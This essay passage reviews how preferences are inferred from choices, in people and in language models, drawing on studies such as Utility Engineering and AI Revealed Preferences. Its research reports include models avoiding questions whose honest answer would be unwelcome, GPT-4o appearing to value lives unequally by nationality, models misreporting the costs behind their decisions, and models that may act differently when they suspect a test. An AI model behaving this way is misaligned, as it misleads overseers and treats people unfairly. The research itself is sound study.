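To have this ability, a machine also needs a description of people's surroundings in terms of what they can do there, in addition to a special description of people themselves. When we say that Ana wants to eat a peach, we think of the peach as something she could buy and hold, and of eating as something she could do with it. A scientific description of the peach as a collection of molecules leaves out these possibilities.

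A machine can't learn to describe Ana as her friends do just by trying to predict her as accurately as possible. The most accurate model might describe nerve cells and contain nothing we would recognise as a desire. Requiring the model to be simple as well as accurate might not help either, because people have used different psychological theories at different times, and the machine could find another that worked as well as any of those. It would have to learn from people how they describe one another. It would then inherit their disagreements, including the differences between Americans and Indians that Miller found.

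### Is there always a preference to find?

The psychologist Paul Slovic thought that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, whereas we have so far supposed that Ana already has one for us to discover. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a poor chance of a larger one. Many chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second. Being asked for a price seems to have drawn their attention to the size of the prize. If so, these people may have had no ranking of the two bets until they had to produce one, and the two questions led them to produce different rankings.

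Infante and colleagues make a similar argument against what they call preference purification, the attempt to work out what someone would have chosen if she had made no mistakes. They think it requires economists who study bias to imagine an "inner rational agent" inside each person, with consistent preferences that the person's psychology distorts before she acts on them. But psychologists have found no such agent, and rational behaviour needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational behaviour does.

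Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made cafeterias a standard example in this debate, would judge Joe's interests by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine a SuperReasoner who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe.

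SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and intelligence and information may not settle that. He also has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can't think of any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. If they are right, removing all of Joe's mistakes could leave him choosing exactly as before, and he has no hidden preference that the cafeteria could satisfy.

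If we required a rational person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit. He could put either first, so we would learn nothing about Joe from his ranking.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends this doubt to the design of AI systems. Many designers assume that people act roughly as though they were maximising a utility or reward function, and that being rational means maximising expected utility. The paper rejects the idea that preferences are basic. People may have values that can't be measured on a single scale, and they have limited time and ability to weigh them, so they often construct their preferences from these values as they go along. A woman choosing between a job near her ailing mother and a better one abroad may have strong reasons for each without yet preferring either. An assistant that inferred a preference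 from her first enquiry about flights would be making the decision for her.

### What a helper can do without a complete ranking

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same product at different prices, and customers who face complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest, though we can safely assume they would rather pay less. It is harder to identify a mistake in a choice between cake and fruit, because comparing bills can't show which one the person prefers.

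*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purifying someone's preferences could then mean making them fit together, without assuming an inner agent who already reasons perfectly. This answers the complaint about the inner agent, but it doesn't by itself settle how much a student values the coffee mug, because valuing it at $3.12 in both situations would be just as consistent as valuing it at $7.12 in both.

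Sometimes a helper has to fill the gaps anyway. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers are inconsistent. Under the proposal, the doctor treats her answers as if she had given some probabilities too much weight and others too little. The doctor estimates these weights, replaces them with the true probabilities, and chooses the treatment that her corrected answers favour.

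This amounts to splitting the patient's answers into a reward function and a faulty planner. Infante and colleagues object that the survey told her the probabilities, so she presumably didn't believe in different ones, and that she may never have been trying to calculate expected utility. They don't object to a doctor adjusting the answers to make them usable, provided the doctor treats this as tidying up incomplete data and doesn't claim to have found out what the patient really wanted.

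A helper can often act without filling the gaps. Bernheim and Rangel's rule may not rank doughnuts against fresh fruit, but if Ana never buys a bruised peach when a good one is available, her friend knows not to bring her the bruised one. Armstrong adds that people's conflicting preferences are seldom completely opposed. He imagines an altruist with violent urges who does charity work and plays aggressive games online. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies his method to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and combines them into a single utility function. Someone else might combine them differently, but Armstrong argues that any reasonable method should avoid the worst outcomes. For example, an AI should not end all human contact because contact is sometimes painful, since hardly anyone's preferences favour total loneliness, however we weigh them.

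This is reassuring about disasters, but less so about small decisions that somebody has to make. The cafeteria manager must put something at the front of the counter. If Joe has no settled preference, she can't justify putting the fruit there by saying he secretly wants it. She can say that fruit is healthier and that Joe won't mind, and he can then disagree with her about how much his health should matter.

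## What can a language model's choices show about its preferences?

Researchers now try to infer the preferences of large language models as well as those of people. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to act as a helpful assistant. In some ways it is easier to study than Ana. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, each time with no memory of the last, and can sometimes inspect the numbers inside the model while it answers. But Dennett's rules for attributing desires begin with what natural selection would lead a creature to want, such as food and safety, so an observer can't use them to decide which desires to attribute to a model first. She also doesn't know in advance what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

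### Choosing between A and B

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

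They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Like noisy rationality with a positive β, this formula includes the assumption that a model tends to choose what it prefers.

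The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems.

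Some of the values were alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a × ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that matches one Japanese life is

N = exp( (b for Japan − b for the United States) / a ).

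Suppose that a is 0.1 and the two values of b differ by 0.23. Then N is 10. But if the variances add up to 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. So if a model hardly responds to the number of lives, a slight tendency to choose one group can make it appear to value those people ten times as much as others.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that noisy rationality exactly describes a model's choices when it has to answer with a single token (a word or part of one). The model gives each possible answer a score and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), where the researcher sets the temperature. She therefore knows β, which she never does with Ana. But the formula would fit equally well if she had told the model to name the option it liked less, so the fit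 doesn't show that the scores measure preference. Buchanan and Foster found that the models they studied rarely produced cycles, but that economically irrelevant features of the question affected their choices.

### Changing the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how much the format of a question affects a model's answers. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They listed the answers in ascending or descending order and told the models to reply with either a number or the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

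They also asked the models to judge cover letters for jobs. Each letter came in two versions that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. There were six of these cultural dimensions, and changing the format affected some much more than others:

| What changed | Smallest and largest shift | Dimensions with a clear shift (p < 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters, or rating each one separately | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
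| Four, five or six points on the rating scale | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Answering as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or not | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Khan and colleagues used one measure for changes between two formats and another for changes among three. Some of the changes are also less trivial than others. Savage switched from one gamble to another after reasoning about his choice, and few people would say this showed he had no preferences.

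Khan and colleagues then tested how GPT-4o values lives in different countries. When it had to choose from four answers, each favouring one country, it ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika's group had found. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. They concluded that models largely construct such answers in response to the question's format.

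But GPT-4o's forced choices favoured some countries over others, which we might not expect if it were indifferent. It may have a weak preference that its training discourages it from expressing, or a habit of breaking ties in favour of certain countries. Neither format is obviously the right one, just as nobody could show whether students really valued a coffee mug at $3.12 or $7.12.

People's choices also depend on context, sometimes in the same way as models' choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose a premium product over an ordinary one about three and a half times as often when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised the rate by 36%. Researchers have found effects in the same direction in people. We therefore can't conclude from unstable answers that a model has no preferences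 unless we are willing to conclude the same about people.

### Do the preferences hold together?

If a model prefers A to B, it should usually prefer an improved version of A to B as well. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test the claim that larger models have more coherent preferences. They took statements from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a series might describe increasingly strong protection for an endangered animal. They kept 100 series and compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

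A model passed on a series and a comparison statement if its chance of choosing a version from the series over the statement never fell as the versions got better. Pass rates across 16 model configurations ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%, with an average of 59.5%. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same series, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better, but this didn't reliably affect how they compared it with another statement.

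The test is strict because one fall anywhere in the series counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not falling, a model would pass about 61% of the time. The random sets of three in Mazeika's study would also often contain outcomes that are easy to rank, while neighbouring versions in a series differ only slightly. So the two studies disagree less about how coherent models are than you would think from their headline numbers.

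The studies disagree about the effect of model size. The medium version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than both the small and large versions, whether or not the models could reason before answering. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time. With reasoning, they passed 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make the small ones more coherent, but they haven't tested this. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it had also written the series, so its advantage may partly reflect its own judgments of what counts as an improvement.

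### From answers to actions

Most of these choices had no consequences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When offered a short and a long version of a task, the models chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The odds of choosing a question were about one-sixth as high when it had a high rating for this feature.

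People have a reason to choose carefully when they must do the task they pick. It isn't clear whether a model minds which task it has to do, and the experiment was partly meant to find that out. A model that avoids sorting 160 words might dislike sorting, or might have learned that it makes mistakes in long lists. Recent models also often suspect that a researcher is testing them, so their choices may show only how they behave in tests. Wang and colleagues think this matters less when no answer is obviously right.

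Wang and colleagues found mixed results on coherence. When models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones tended to produce fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). But some models mostly chose whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Leaving out the worst of these weakened the correlation to −0.60. For work tasks, the correlation among the remaining models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika's group averaged over the two orders, which treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. As with Joe in the cafeteria, the question is whether a habit of choosing the first option is a mistake or part of what a model prefers.

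Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language models judged the entries in pairs without being told what the sponsor had offered.

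| What differed between the two entries | How often the first one won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| A description of the model as "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, although the models could clearly produce better work. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but that would make it odd that harmful outcomes made their work worse. However, Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the wording alone may have had this effect. The simplest explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how models answer questions about outcomes and are weak evidence of what they will work for.

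### Generous answers, selfish play

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, inferred models' preferences and errors together, as Evans and colleagues did for the walker looking for lunch. Their method allows for a model that discounts the future, looks only one step ahead, repeats its last choice, chooses noisily or occasionally chooses at random. It starts by favouring explanations with few errors, much as Dennett's observer does.

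In one study, three language models answered standard questionnaires about sharing money and protecting the environment, then played three games with a partner. In one game, each token a player contributed returned less than one token to that player but more than one token to the pair in total. The models' questionnaire answers suggested that they valued the other person's money about as much as their own. In the games, their choices put almost no weight on their partner's money.

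Short-sightedness might explain selfish play early in a game, if generosity leads to better results later. But the models still kept more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. However, the prompt disclosed that the partner followed a fixed rule, so the models may have seen little reason to be generous to it.

Models' descriptions of their own preferences can also be wrong. Researchers first relied mainly on surveys and later turned to what models choose in detailed scenarios, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) recounts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the two in medical diagnosis. Four models, one of them GPT-5 in a version that reasons very little, had to call a patient ill, call the patient healthy or defer the decision. The expected costs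 are

- calling the patient ill: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- calling the patient healthy: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: cost of deferring

where p is the probability of illness. As with Nora's umbrella, the choice alone can't separate the probability from the cost. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for p separately and worked out which costs best explained its decisions. They also asked the models what costs they were using.

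The costs the models reported matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while the inferred costs matched between 61% and 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues had chosen them to fit those decisions. Even so, the gap was large for GPT-5 with little reasoning, where the reported costs matched at most 28% of decisions and the inferred costs matched 82%. The gap almost vanished for Meta's Llama-4 Scout when the model reported its costs for a specific patient.

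Telling the models the true probability should have changed only their beliefs, but it also changed the preferences that best explained their decisions, as if they had come to dislike deferring more. This would be like Ana beginning to dislike doughnuts because her friend told her that the fruit was fresh. Explaining a model's behaviour by separate beliefs and preferences may therefore work within one prompt but fail when the prompt changes.

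### Checking against what the developers know

Nobody has a person's true reward function to compare with an inferred one, but researchers know at least something about how a language model was trained. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning to try to reconstruct a model's training goals. An observer who knows the reward used in training can compare it with the inferred one. But a good match wouldn't show that the model wants that reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores, and a model could have learned that behaviour while pursuing something else. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against treating the training reward as the model's own values.

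Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, used what they knew about training in a different way. They borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and a speaker must choose among eight remarks, from "terrible" to "not amazing" and beyond. The value of a remark is

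U = w₁ × (how informative it is) + w₂ × (how good it makes the baker feel) + w₃ × (how well it conveys the speaker's balance of honesty and kindness)

and the speaker chooses with noisy rationality. People who are trying to be both honest and kind often choose "not amazing". The weights inferred for language models moved in the expected direction when Murthy and colleagues told the models to be informative or kind, but they moved further than people's weights do.

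Murthy and colleagues then trained two small models on two sets of human or synthetic feedback, using two training methods. They expected feedback that rewarded truthfulness to make the models give more weight to information. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback, so an observer who knew only the feedback would have missed much of what shaped the models' choices.

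Researchers can check inferred preferences more directly by telling models what to prioritise. Abels and colleagues told their models to adopt 23 sets of priorities and compared the inferred preferences with those instructions. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. When models were told to care only about reducing inequality, the average inferred weight on that goal was 0.98 out of 1. When they were told to care only about the environment, the average weight was 0.99 in one game but 0.42 in another, where players shared a resource that they could use up. The models may have followed the instruction less well in that game. Or the method may have failed to distinguish concern for the environment from concern for income, since using less of the resource can protect both.

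### Whose preferences are they?

On Dennett's view, a language model has whatever desires belong to the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. If preferences inferred in one setting predicted what a model did in very different ones, that would be evidence that it has such desires. Abels and colleagues found some evidence of this kind, since what they inferred from one game helped to predict choices in the others. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is evidence against such desires, because utilities that predicted nearly every choice failed to predict effort. A rival interpretation is that the model answers as a well-mannered assistant would. If this interpretation is shorter and predicts the model's behaviour equally well, it would be the better one by Dennett's test.

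The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues think of a language model as playing characters. Ajayi and colleagues describe this view as treating a model as a superposition of many possible characters, without one stable identity. On this view, if a model's output states a preference for Japanese lives, that is evidence about the character it is playing, just as an actor's lines are evidence about Macbeth. Instructions easily change the preferences inferred from a model's choices, which supports this view. In the games, the average weight models gave to their partner's money was 0.05 when they were told to care only about their own money, and 0.93 when they were told to care only about their partner's.

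An actor also has desires of his own, which might show if he kept steering different roles towards the same end. Similarly, a preference that persisted across many characters, even when the instructions opposed it, would be evidence that it belonged to the model. The preferences that Wang and colleagues found in 20 models don't show this, because the models may all have been playing much the same assistant. The distinction between model and character may not be sharp, however. Ajayi and colleagues cite research in which characters corresponded to stable representations inside the model, so a character that a model nearly always plays might be as good a candidate for having preferences as anything else in the model.

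Other philosophers, including Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, look for both the right behaviour and suitable representations inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence of such representations. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers inside a model, to predict the utilities they had fitted to its choices. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

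This shows that the model contains the information, but not what the model uses it for. The numbers might represent what most people would prefer, which would help a model predict text. Someone has to decide what the numbers mean, as with the unnamed variables in Alice's poker program.

Changing the numbers would be a better test than reading them. Suppose a researcher raised the number for one outcome, and the model then chose that outcome more often, worked harder for it and made plans to bring it about, whichever character it was playing. This would be strong evidence that the number guides the model's behaviour. To call the number a desire, she would still have to assume that the model tends to pursue what it wants.
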